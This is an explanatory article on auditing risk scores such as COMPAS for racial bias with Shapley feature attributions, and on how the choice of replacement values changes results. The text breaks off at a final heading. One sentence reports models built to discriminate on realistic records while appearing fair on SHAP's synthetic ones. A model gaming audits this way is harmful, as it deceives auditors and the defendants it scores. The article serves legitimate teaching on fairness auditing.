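# Auditing a predictive model for racial bias with feature attributions, and what such an audit can show

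## What is a feature attribution, and what is a model-level audit?

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one piece of information about a person moved a statistical model's prediction away from a reference value. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, fall ill, do well in a job or commit another offence. Many of the models are too complicated for anyone to follow, so researchers have built methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. An auditor who suspects racial bias can then look at the share attributed to race, or to information that stands in for race.

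### Models, scores and groups

A predictive model is a function that takes a list of facts about a person, called features, and returns a guess about something unknown. To obtain this function, a developer usually gathers past cases with recorded outcomes, called labels, and a learning algorithm searches for the function whose outputs best match them (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan 2023, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, chapter *Classification*). The output is typically a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. For example, a court might detain everyone who scores 5 or more. The label is often a substitute for what the developer wants to predict. Developers who want to predict crime have data on arrests, which depend on policing as well as on what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* counts this problem among the common errors of measurement.

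An invented score for people awaiting trial has two features: whether the person has a prior arrest, and whether the person is Black. Everyone starts with 2 points, a prior arrest adds 4, and being Black adds 1. Half of the population is Black and half is white. 60% of the Black people and 20% of the white people have a prior arrest.

| Person | Share of population | Score |
|---|---|---|
| White, no prior arrest | 40% | 2 |
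| Black, no prior arrest | 20% | 3 |
| White, prior arrest | 10% | 6 |
| Black, prior arrest | 30% | 7 |

The average score is 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.1.

Few real scores use race so openly. COMPAS, a tool that many American states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, does not take race as an input. But a model can pick up race through a proxy, which is another feature that carries information about race. The standard example is the ZIP code, which tracks race because American housing is segregated. A prior arrest is also a proxy in the invented population, where 75% of the people who have one are Black, compared with 50% of the whole population. Barocas and his co-authors show that many features, each only faintly related to group membership, can together identify a person's group with high accuracy, so deleting the race column may leave the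 model's behaviour almost unchanged. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much more than correlation with race a feature needs to count as a proxy.

Auditors have several ways to compare racial groups without opening the model. The group gap is the difference between two groups' average scores, or between their rates of favourable decisions. Black people in the example average 5.4 points and white people 2.8, a gap of 2.6. With a detention threshold of 5, the court would detain 60% of Black people and 20% of white people. (The extra point for race changes nobody's decision at that threshold, since 2 and 3 both fall below it and 6 and 7 both lie above.)

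Error rates compare a model's predictions with what happened afterwards. When a model predicts reoffending, the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it flagged as risky, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders it did not flag. An auditor compares each rate across groups. Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and actual frequency. For example, if a score is calibrated by group, then among people with a predicted risk of 30%, 30% of the Black people and 30% of the white people reoffend.

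These measures can conflict. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, which was the standard the tool's makers used. Computer scientists soon proved that no score can meet both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, as happens in nearly all realistic cases. Scholars have since proposed other statistical measures, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the conflict remains.

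A group gap also doesn't show which inputs produced it. Based on the two averages alone, the 2.6-point gap in the example could come entirely from race or entirely from arrests. Features can also affect a group's predictions when the gap is zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group through one feature and penalises it through another, so that the two effects cancel in the final predictions. To find such effects, an auditor has to separate each feature's contribution to the predictions.

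### How the Shapley value divides a prediction

The usual tool for feature attribution is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For a predictive model, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between one person's prediction and the reference value. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of explainable AI, calls Shapley values the de facto standard for data in tables.

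An auditor can attribute a defendant's score to individual features by considering them one at a time. An auditor who knows nothing about the defendant can only estimate the average score. The auditor revises that estimate after learning of a prior arrest, and again after learning the defendant's race, crediting each revision to the feature just learned. The size of a revision can depend on what the auditor already knew, so the Shapley value averages a feature's revisions over every possible order of learning the features.

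There is an obstacle. The model needs every input. The invented rule cannot return a score for "prior arrest, race unknown", because the formula has a slot for race and something has to go into it. The auditor therefore fills the slot with values from a reference distribution, runs the model on each completed record and averages the results. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, writes this as

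$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X_R\sim D_R}\bigl[f(x_S,X_R)\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the model, $S$ is the set of features held at the person's own values $x_S$, $R$ is the set of remaining features, and $D_R$ is the reference distribution for them. The auditor may draw the replacements without regard to the features held fixed (marginal), from people who share those features (conditional), or according to a causal model (interventional), and may draw them from everyone or from a narrower comparison group.

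With $N$ for the full set of $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the amount that feature $i$ adds once the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when all the features are put in random order. With two features there are only two orders, so each bracket gets a weight of one half.

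Now take a Black defendant with a prior arrest, whose score is 7, and draw the replacement values independently from the whole population. The calculation needs four averages:

- With nothing known, the average score is 2 + 4 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.1, since 40% of the population has a prior arrest and 50% is Black.
- With only the prior arrest known, it is 2 + 4 + 0.5 = 6.5.
- With only race known, it is 2 + 1.6 + 1 = 4.6.
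- With both known, it is 7.

| Order of revealing | Prior arrest adds | Race adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prior arrest, then race | 6.5 − 4.1 = 2.4 | 7 − 6.5 = 0.5 |
| Race, then prior arrest | 7 − 4.6 = 2.4 | 4.6 − 4.1 = 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.4 | 0.5 |

The prior arrest accounts for 2.4 of the 2.9 points that separate this defendant from the average, and race accounts for 0.5. The rule adds a whole point for race, but the attribution is only half a point because the average score already includes half a point for race. In any rule that adds up its terms, a marginal attribution equals the feature's coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the average value, which is 4 × (1 − 0.4) for the arrest and 1 × (1 − 0.5) for race. A white defendant with a prior arrest gets the same 2.4 for the arrest and −0.5 for race, for a score of 6. The two defendants' race attributions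 therefore differ by the full point that the rule adds.

Order makes no difference here because the two features do not interact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a small example with features that do. The model multiplies two features, both equal to 1, and both replacement values are 0. Whichever feature comes first adds 0, since the product is still 0, and the other then adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature one half. If one feature's replacement value is 1 instead, that feature gets 0 and the other gets 1, although neither the model nor the prediction has changed.

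Researchers favour the Shapley formula over other ways of sharing out a prediction because it is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the reference value. In the example, 2.4 + 0.5 = 7 − 4.1.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get equal attributions.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
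- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Shapley's own list had three axioms because his first combined efficiency and dummy, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*. The proof of uniqueness starts from simple games, each of which has value 1 if every feature in some set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives nothing to features outside $T$, and symmetry and efficiency then require an equal split among those inside it. Any value function is a weighted sum of such games after the reference value is subtracted so that it starts from zero, so linearity determines its attributions.

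The axioms constrain how $v$ is divided, but not how the auditor constructs $v$. If a model has no race input, the dummy axiom ensures that race gets an attribution of zero when the auditor uses marginal replacement values. With conditional values, the attribution may not be zero, because learning a person's race changes which replacement values the auditor draws for the other features. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and they ask researchers to report the reference distribution along with the attributions.

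Computation is a more practical limit. A model with $d$ features has $2^d$ sets to evaluate, and Sarpong and Commey write that exact calculation generally becomes infeasible at about 20 features. Auditors then average over a random sample of orders or use a shortcut for a particular type of model. SHAP, the software method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, made such approximations widely available. It uses marginal replacement values by default.

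### Explaining the model or explaining the world

The 0.5 points for race describe the scoring rule. They would be just as correct if race had no connection with reoffending, or if half the arrest records were wrong. David Watson, a statistician at University College London, calls this kind of finding a model-level explanation in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics* (2021). It explains why the model made its prediction, whether or not the prediction is true. A system-level explanation is about the part of the world that the model describes. It has to respect the real dependencies among the features, and it provisionally assumes that the prediction is right.

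*Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) illustrates the difference with a patient, Jack, whom a model diagnoses with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. Jack may want to know what in the model led to that output. If his doctor enters a lower heart rate, changes nothing else in the record, and the diagnosis disappears, that is a good answer at the model level. But Jack may want to know what is happening in his body, and the experiment could be worthless for that purpose. His heart rate may merely accompany some unrecorded mechanism that causes the disease. Or a real drop in heart rate might change his other measurements too, so that the edited record describes a patient who could not exist.

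A model can predict well and still give a false picture of the world. Watson retells a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2015, in which a neural network for sorting pneumonia patients rated those with asthma as unlikely to die. Doctors knew these patients were in great danger and sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra attention improved their chances. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" was a true model-level explanation, but asthma does not itself make pneumonia less dangerous. A hospital that relied on the network to decide who needed intensive care could have seriously harmed patients.

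Model-level questions are also far easier to answer than questions about a defendant's life, which nobody can rerun with one fact changed. If the model is fixed, gives the same output each time and is open to queries, an auditor can change one input and see how the output changes. In the invented score, switching race from Black to white while keeping the prior arrest lowers the score from 7 to 6, and no hidden third factor can have caused the drop.

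Watson uses the distinction to resolve a long dispute over replacement values. Some researchers criticise marginal attributions because they ignore dependencies among features and so test the model on impossible people, such as teenage grandmothers. Others reply that the model accepts any combination of inputs, so explaining it should include testing such combinations. Watson thinks each side is right about a different target of explanation. His main example for the model level is racial discrimination. A patient who suspects that race drove his diagnosis needs to find out what the algorithm has learned, including any errors, and marginal attributions suit that purpose.

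A model-level audit examines what a model has learned, whether or not that matches the world. For the invented score, it shows whether the rule adds points for being Black, and how many relative to the average person. It cannot show why 60% of Black people and only 20% of white people have a prior arrest, or whether race, through policing or housing, helped create the record for which the rule adds 4 points. Many different histories would produce the same four rows of the table. To choose among them, an investigator needs causal assumptions, for instance about what leads to an arrest, and Watson warns that such assumptions can be difficult or even impossible to test.

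Watson pairs audits with the model level, but only loosely. In *Rational Shapley Values* he recommends marginal attributions for "certain instances" of auditing, and he argues throughout that the purpose of an inquiry should determine the method. Whether the formula uses race is a model-level question. But an auditor may instead want to know how far racial inequality outside the formula feeds into Black defendants' scores, which is a system-level question that a marginal attribution of 0.5 does not answer.

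## How does an auditor use attributions to look for racial bias?

One defendant's attributions can't show how a model treats racial groups, so an auditor chooses an output, a population and a reference distribution, computes attributions for everyone in the population, and compares them by race. The auditor then tests the difference between groups and reports how uncertain it is. Several researchers have done this for COMPAS, because the journalists who accused it of bias also published their data.

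### The COMPAS scores and the 2016 dispute

Most people who enter jail in Broward County, Florida, fill in a COMPAS questionnaire. The software, built by Northpointe, turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new offence, of a violent offence and of failing to appear in court. Northpointe counts 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

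In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) argued that the software was biased against Black people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated every medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

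| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| People with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the second and third rows. Northpointe defended the score with the kind of comparison in the last row, and ProPublica answered that a score can look unbiased to a judge and still be unfair to the defendants it wrongly flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right about what they measured. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, use a known identity to show why the rows conflict:

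$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The first factor is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of $p$, their false positive rates must differ.

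Researchers still debate these data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, though it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) used three causal estimation methods and reported racial bias of 12% to 19%. None of these figures is a feature attribution, which would divide a defendant's score among the model's inputs.

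### Computing and comparing the attributions

An auditor of COMPAS has to choose whether to explain the ten-point score or the label, and that choice can determine the result. Under the invented rule, the extra point for race changed nobody's detention decision, so an audit of the decisions would have missed it. The choice of population can also affect the result, because race may matter little among defendants in general but much more among those with high scores.

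The auditor should also choose the reference distribution before seeing any results. Someone who tries ten reference distributions and reports the one that gives the largest racial difference will usually find some difference, and an ordinary significance test does not correct for the nine discarded attempts.

If the auditor can run the model, software can compute the attributions. If not, the auditor can train a surrogate model on recorded inputs and scores and compute attributions for the surrogate, though it may work differently from the original. Mase and colleagues needed neither the original model nor a surrogate. They estimated the value of knowing a set of features by averaging the outputs for real defendants who matched the person whose score was being explained on all of those features, which makes theirs a conditional attribution. Their population was 5,278 Black and white defendants,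 and the output was 1 for a medium or high score and 0 for a low one.

Because each person's attributions sum to the prediction minus the reference value, the racial differences in average attributions add up to the group gap:

| Feature | Black average | White average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.067 | −0.101 | 0.168 |
| Prior convictions | 0.016 | −0.024 | 0.040 |
| Age | 0.012 | −0.018 | 0.030 |
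| Severity of charge | 0.003 | −0.004 | 0.007 |
| Gender | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.098 | −0.148 | 0.246 |

Black defendants received a medium or high score 24.6 percentage points more often than white defendants, and race accounts for 68% of that gap. COMPAS has no race input, so the 68% measures how much a defendant's race helps predict the score, including as a proxy for questionnaire answers missing from ProPublica's data. Mase and colleagues do not conclude whether COMPAS is fair, because a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of the effects. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) extends this kind of attribution to other fairness measures, including error rates. It divides a measure between the groups, then divides each group's part among the features, and adds a statistical test.

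Averages can hide differences between two distributions. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) therefore proposes training a second model to predict each person's group from the attributions of the other features. The auditor scores the predictions by their AUC, which for race is the probability that the second model rates a random Black person as more likely to be Black than a random white person. Ferrara includes a proof that the AUC is exactly 0.5, no better than chance, when the attributions are independent of group. The AUC also shows how much the attributions differ between groups. However, a high AUC does not mean that the audited model uses race. Even if the invented rule dropped its race term, an auditor could predict race from the arrest attributions better than chance, because more Black people than white people have a prior arrest.

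The last step is to report uncertainty. *φ-Table* (2025) lists four sources: the random draws in the calculation, the background sample, the fitted model and the choice of people to explain. Mase and colleagues addressed uncertainty from the choice of people with a Bayesian bootstrap. They gave every defendant a random weight, recomputed the averages, and repeated this 1,000 times to see how much the results varied.

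Auditors who use a surrogate also have to check whether retraining it would change the result. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. In their lending example, when a model is retrained 20 times on the same data, income can rank first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models. Because the theorem concerns rankings, it casts doubt mainly on the claim that race matters more than ZIP code, and less on the claim that race matters at all.

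### Shuffling race as a control

A flexible model will fit accidental patterns in almost any column of data, so race can receive a small attribution even if it is useless for prediction. Averaging the absolute values of the attributions makes this worse, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2020) introduced a control for this problem.

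They trained a surrogate on the ProPublica data to predict whether a defendant would get a low COMPAS score. The surrogate used gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. Its AUC was 0.83, meaning that when one defendant with a low score was paired with one with a higher score, it ranked the two correctly 83% of the time. They then made a copy of the race column and shuffled its entries among defendants, which kept the number of people of each race the same.

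The mean absolute attribution was 0.05 for race and 0.01 for shuffled race. Being white raised a defendant's chance of a low score and being Black reduced it. Jain and colleagues also compared the attributions of Black and white defendants with the same outcome, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one group's attributions would have to move to match the other group's distribution. The distance was 0.100 among people who did not reoffend and 0.110 among those who did. With shuffled race, the distances were 0.012 and 0.010, respectively.

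The auditor has to shuffle the race column before training the model. Shuffling it after training an additive model changes which people get positive and negative attributions, but the average size of those attributions stays the same. When the model is trained on the shuffled column, race's coefficient can shrink towards zero because the column no longer helps to predict anything.

A single shuffle gives only one number for comparison. An auditor who repeated the exercise 1,000 times could report a p-value, the share of runs in which the result for shuffled race matched or exceeded the result for real race. Jain and colleagues reported neither a p-value nor a confidence interval for the 0.05. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) derives such an interval and states that no method for one existed before.

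The control rules out noise, but shuffling race also breaks its links to any facts missing from the surrogate's inputs. If Black and white defendants tend to answer some part of the questionnaire differently, the surrogate will predict scores better with real race than with shuffled race, even though race is not an input to COMPAS. Jain and colleagues also mistakenly equate a negligible race attribution with demographic parity, which requires scores to be independent of race. Deleting the race term from the invented rule would reduce race's marginal attribution to zero, but prior arrests alone would still leave a gap of 1.6 points between the groups.

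### Watson's audit

Watson did his own audit of COMPAS in *Rational Shapley Values* and describes it in more detail in his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (2021). Northpointe has released neither its code nor its training data, so he trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to imitate the violence score. The forest's features were age, number of priors, whether the charge was a felony, race and sex. The population was again 5,278 Black and white defendants.

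On cases held out of training, the forest accounted for about 54% of the variation in the scores. Its mean squared error was 2.9, so it typically missed by about 1.7 points on the ten-point scale. Watson attributes this error to questionnaire items missing from ProPublica's data, and he warns that his conclusions apply to the imitation rather than to COMPAS itself.

Watson concentrated on the 264 defendants with the highest predicted scores, roughly the top 5%. Of these, 94% were Black, compared with 60% of the whole population. This difference justifies a closer look, but younger age or longer records could explain it. He then computed marginal, conditional and interventional attributions relative to all the defendants. Age and priors generally received the largest attributions. Race received a nonzero attribution in all three versions, and its interventional attribution was larger than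 its marginal one. He had assumed that age, sex and race can influence a person's record and charge, so the interventional attribution for race included some of the effect of record and charge.

For a second comparison, he chose 356 defendants who were at most 33 years old, had at least one prior, and had a predicted score in the bottom half. Of these, 48% were Black. This let him compare people at high risk with people of similar age who also had a record but whom the forest rated as much safer. Against this group, the average attributions for race rose slightly.

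Black defendants consistently had positive race attributions, and white defendants generally had negative ones. Watson checked the difference with Kruskal–Wallis tests, which rank all the attributions together and compare the two groups' ranks. The difference was significant (p below 0.001) for all three kinds of attribution and both comparison groups. The gap between Black and white defendants' marginal race attributions was also significantly larger when they were compared with the 356 than with everyone (t = 3.874, p below 0.001). Watson called the results "strong evidence of racial bias" and considered the evidence stronger with the narrower comparison group.

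### Selecting comparators by their scores

Two of Watson's criteria, age and having a prior, make the comparison group more like the high-risk defendants. The third selects people by the forest's own predictions, which the audit is supposed to explain. If the forest predicts higher risk for people because they are Black, a group chosen for its low predictions will contain fewer Black people as a result.

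If a rule adds up its terms and gives $c$ points for being Black, a Black defendant's marginal race attribution is $c$ times the share of the comparison group that is not Black. That is 0.40$c$ against all defendants and 0.52$c$ against the 356, a 30% increase with no change in the rule. If $c$ is zero, the attribution is zero no matter how the comparison group is selected.

This arithmetic can explain a larger attribution for Black defendants, but not a larger gap between Black and white defendants. A white defendant's attribution would go from −0.60$c$ to −0.48$c$, so the gap would be $c$ in both cases. For the gap to grow, the effect of race in the forest must depend on the other features. The forest may add more points for being Black when a defendant is young and has a record, which would be a real finding about the model. Or selecting cases by score may have picked out those in which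 race has an unusually large effect. Young people with a record tend to score high, and some of those who scored low may have done so because they are white.

Watson applied all three criteria at once, so his result does not distinguish between these explanations. An auditor could separate them by repeating the calculation against everyone aged 33 or under who had a prior, regardless of score. If the gap were still larger than against the whole population, selection by score could not be the cause.

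### Significance and size

A p-value below 0.001 means that a difference this large would be rare if there were no true difference. It does not show whether the difference is large enough to matter. A t-value is a difference divided by its standard error, which shrinks as the groups grow. A t-value of 3.874 corresponds to a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations with two groups of 50 people, but less than 0.1 with two groups of 5,000.

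Attributions are especially prone to this problem because they can vary so little within a group. In the invented rule, every Black person has a marginal race attribution of 0.5 and every white person has −0.5. The Kruskal–Wallis test would give a tiny p-value for any sizeable sample, and the p-value would be the same if the rule added a hundredth of a point for race instead of a whole point. Significant results were therefore likely if Watson's forest made any consistent use of race. His tests also treat the defendants as separate pieces of evidence, although all their attributions come from one forest. If that forest gives race too much weight, the error affects everyone's attributions, and adding more defendants does not reduce it.

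The plots in Watson's thesis are more informative about the size of the race attributions, which mostly lie within a point of zero on a scale where the forest's typical error is 1.7 points. Half a point could move a defendant from low to medium risk, but only if the score is near the boundary. An auditor could report how many defendants would change category without the contribution of race, which would mean more to a court than a t-value.

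Only about 16 of the 264 high-risk defendants were white, so any racial comparison within that group relies on very few white people. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) offers intervals for group gaps that adapt to the size of the group, and tries them on COMPAS data. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) studies how well attributions match human reasoning. Alongside a Kruskal–Wallis test, it reports bootstrap confidence intervals and Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

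### Deciding whether to sue

Watson illustrates the use of his audit with a 21-year-old Black defendant who has a single prior and a place in the highest risk group. The defendant is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS, and values the possible results as follows:

| | Model is biased | Model is not biased |
|---|---|---|
| Sue | 5 | −1 |
| Do not sue | 0 | 0 |

If $p$ is the probability that the model is biased, the expected value of suing is $5p-(1-p)=6p-1$, which is positive whenever $p$ exceeds one sixth. Watson assumes that the defendant initially sets $p$ at one half, which gives suing an expected value of 2 before anyone computes an attribution. An audit could change the decision only if it lowered $p$ below one sixth, which would require a result more than five times as likely for an unbiased model as for a biased one.

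Watson acknowledges that both comparison groups lead to the same action. He prefers the narrower one because it raises the probability of bias further, which raises the expected reward. For example, the expected reward of suing is 3.8 at a probability of 0.8 and 4.4 at 0.9. But the defendant files the same lawsuit either way, with the same chance of winning. Choosing the group with the higher expected reward would favour whichever one made the model look most biased, even if that group was misleading.

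The audit would matter more to a defendant who initially put the probability of bias at 10%. Suing would then have an expected value of −0.4, and a result more than 1.8 times as likely with bias as without it would change the decision. To judge whether Watson's result meets that standard, the defendant would need to know how often an audit of an unbiased score produces a gap like the one Watson found. Watson's p-value is not that frequency, because it assumes no true difference in the attributions. A forest trained to imitate an unbiased score could still give race a nonzero attribution if race helped predict the missing questionnaire answers.

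## What should stand in for the features left out?

To find out what a prior arrest adds to a defendant's score, an auditor still has to give the model a value for race. Researchers have proposed three ways to choose replacement values and disagree about which is right. For the Black defendant with a prior arrest, race receives 0.5, 0.775 or 0.9 points, depending on the choice. The scoring rule, the defendant and the comparison group (the whole population) are the same in all three cases.

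### Three ways to draw the replacements

Watson's value function averages the model's output $f(x_S, X_R)$ over a reference distribution $D_R$ for the features left out. The three versions differ only in that distribution:

| Attribution | $D_R$ | Where the replacement values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $P(X_R)$ | Anyone in the comparison group |
| Conditional | $P(X_R \mid X_S = x_S)$ | People in the comparison group who share the fixed features |
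| Interventional | $P(X_R \mid do(X_S = x_S))$ | A causal model of what people would be like if someone set the fixed features to $x_S$ |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the symbol $do$ to distinguish setting a feature from observing it. In the invented population, people with a prior arrest are more likely than others to be Black, so observing an arrest raises the probability that the person is Black, but arresting someone doesn't change their race. If the features are independent, the three distributions are identical and so are the attributions.

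The names are not standard. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the marginal version "interventional", as does much of the literature, including Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy. In that usage, the auditor intervenes on the model's inputs, setting the value for race and leaving the others unchanged. In an interventional attribution as defined here, the imagined change happens to the person and can alter their other features before those features reach the model. An "interventional" attribution for race could therefore be either 0.5 or 0.9 in the example.

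Marginal replacement can also be done in two ways: an auditor can fill all the empty slots with one real person's values, or fill each slot from a different person. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that the results can differ. Their example model multiplies two features that are always equal, both 0 for half the population and both 1 for the other half. The average output is 0.5 if both values come from the same person and 0.25 if the auditor draws them separately. The choice makes no difference for a rule that adds up its terms, like the invented score.

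### The running example under each version

With marginal replacement, the average score was 4.1 with nothing fixed, 6.5 with only the prior arrest fixed, 4.6 with only race fixed, and 7 with both fixed. Only the 6.5 and 4.6 could differ under another replacement method.

For the conditional version, the auditor averages over people who share the fixed feature:

- Among people with a prior arrest, 75% are Black, so the average score is 2 + 4 + 0.75 = 6.75.
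- Among Black people, 60% have a prior arrest, so the average score is 2 + 4 × 0.6 + 1 = 5.4.

For the interventional version, the auditor needs a causal model. Suppose that race affects whether a person gets arrested, for instance through policing, and that nothing else affects both:

- Giving everyone a prior arrest leaves their race alone, so 50% are still Black and the average is 2 + 4 + 0.5 = 6.5.
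- Making everyone Black would give them all the arrest rate of Black people, which is 60%, so the average is 5.4.

The Shapley value again averages what each feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

| | Marginal | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race first | 4.6 − 4.1 = 0.5 | 5.4 − 4.1 = 1.3 | 5.4 − 4.1 = 1.3 |
| Race second | 7 − 6.5 = 0.5 | 7 − 6.75 = 0.25 | 7 − 6.5 = 0.5 |
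| **Race attribution** | **0.5** | **0.775** | **0.9** |
| Prior arrest first | 6.5 − 4.1 = 2.4 | 6.75 − 4.1 = 2.65 | 6.5 − 4.1 = 2.4 |
| Prior arrest second | 7 − 4.6 = 2.4 | 7 − 5.4 = 1.6 | 7 − 5.4 = 1.6 |
| **Prior arrest attribution** | **2.4** | **2.125** | **2.0** |

Each pair of attributions adds up to 2.9, so any increase in race's attribution reduces the prior arrest's by the same amount. Switching from the marginal to the interventional version moves 0.4 points to race. In the interventional version, fixing race raises the chance of a prior arrest from 40% to 60%, which is worth 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 points. This happens only when race comes first, so averaging over the two orders halves it to 0.4.

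Switching from the interventional to the conditional version moves 0.125 points back to the prior arrest. Knowing about the arrest raises the probability that the person is Black from 50% to 75%, which adds 0.25 points to the arrest's contribution in one of the two orders, or 0.125 on average. In a causal model where race affects arrests but not the reverse, changing the arrest record does not change the probability that the person is Black.

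### The case for marginal replacement

The dispute began with Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP, which defined the value of a set of features by conditional replacement. Because conditional distributions are hard to compute, their software treated the features as independent and used marginal replacement as an approximation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argued that the definition was wrong and should have used marginal replacement.

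They start from the observation that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the world outside. A defendant's actual race and record normally match the values in the computer, but an auditor can pull the two apart by typing in something else. Setting the race input to "Black" has no effect on the arrest input. The remaining inputs therefore keep their usual distribution, which gives

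$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_R)]$$

where $Y$ is the model's output, $X_S$ now stands for values in the computer, and the average on the right uses marginal replacement. The auditor needs no theory about defendants' lives, since the only causal fact in the argument is that the program computes its output from its inputs.

Conditional replacement, by contrast, can credit a feature that the model never uses. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a model that returns its first feature and ignores its second, in a population where both features are 1 for half the people and 0 for the rest. For a person with two 1s, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5. If the auditor learns the second feature first, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1, because the first feature must also be 1. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.25. With marginal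 replacement, the ignored feature gets 0 and the other gets 0.5.

This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which applies to the value function $v$, not the model $f$. The second feature contributes to $v$ when $v$ is built from conditional averages, even though it contributes nothing to $f$.

Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a conditional attribution may give a large share of a prediction to a feature that the model must not use and doesn't use. An auditor may then wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to that feature. In a linear model of diabetes that used only three of its ten available features, they found that conditional replacement gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. If one of those seven had been race, the developer could have faced an accusation of using it, which anyone could refute by reading the model's formula.

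### The case for conditional replacement

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, defend the original definition. They argue that the value of a set of features should be the best estimate of the model's prediction that someone could make knowing only those features. Under squared error, the best estimate is the conditional average. An auditor who knows only that a defendant is Black should guess a score of 5.4, the average for Black people in the example. Marginal replacement gives 4.6, which is 0.8 points too low. Attributions are usually explained by imagining an auditor who learns about a defendant one fact at a time. Taken literally, that describes the conditional version.

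The other main objection to marginal replacement is that it can create impossible records. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a dataset in which one column is the product of two others. If the auditor keeps two of these columns and draws the third from another record, the product will almost certainly be wrong. The training data contained no such record, so the model's output for it may have little to do with what the model learned. Criminal records have similar constraints. An auditor who keeps a defendant's age of 19 and draws the other features from other people could create a record of a 19-year-old whose first conviction was 25 years ago.

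A developer could exploit this weakness. Slack and colleagues (2020, cited by Kumar and colleagues) built models that discriminated on realistic records but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones SHAP generates, so the attributions made the models look fair.

The objection matters more for some models and datasets than for others. In the invented population, all four combinations of race and record exist and the rule applies the same formula to each, so the rule never has to extrapolate under marginal replacement. The objection is more serious for a random forest or neural network trained on many related features, because large parts of the space of possible records contain no real people.

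Both sides ran experiments, but the results can't show which approach is right, because each side measured error against the attribution its own method is meant to estimate. Aas and colleagues simulated data with three features and measured each method's distance from the true conditional attribution. SHAP's marginal approximation did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and found that marginal attributions were more accurate, but they took the correct answer to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is the marginal attribution.

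### Estimating the conditional distribution

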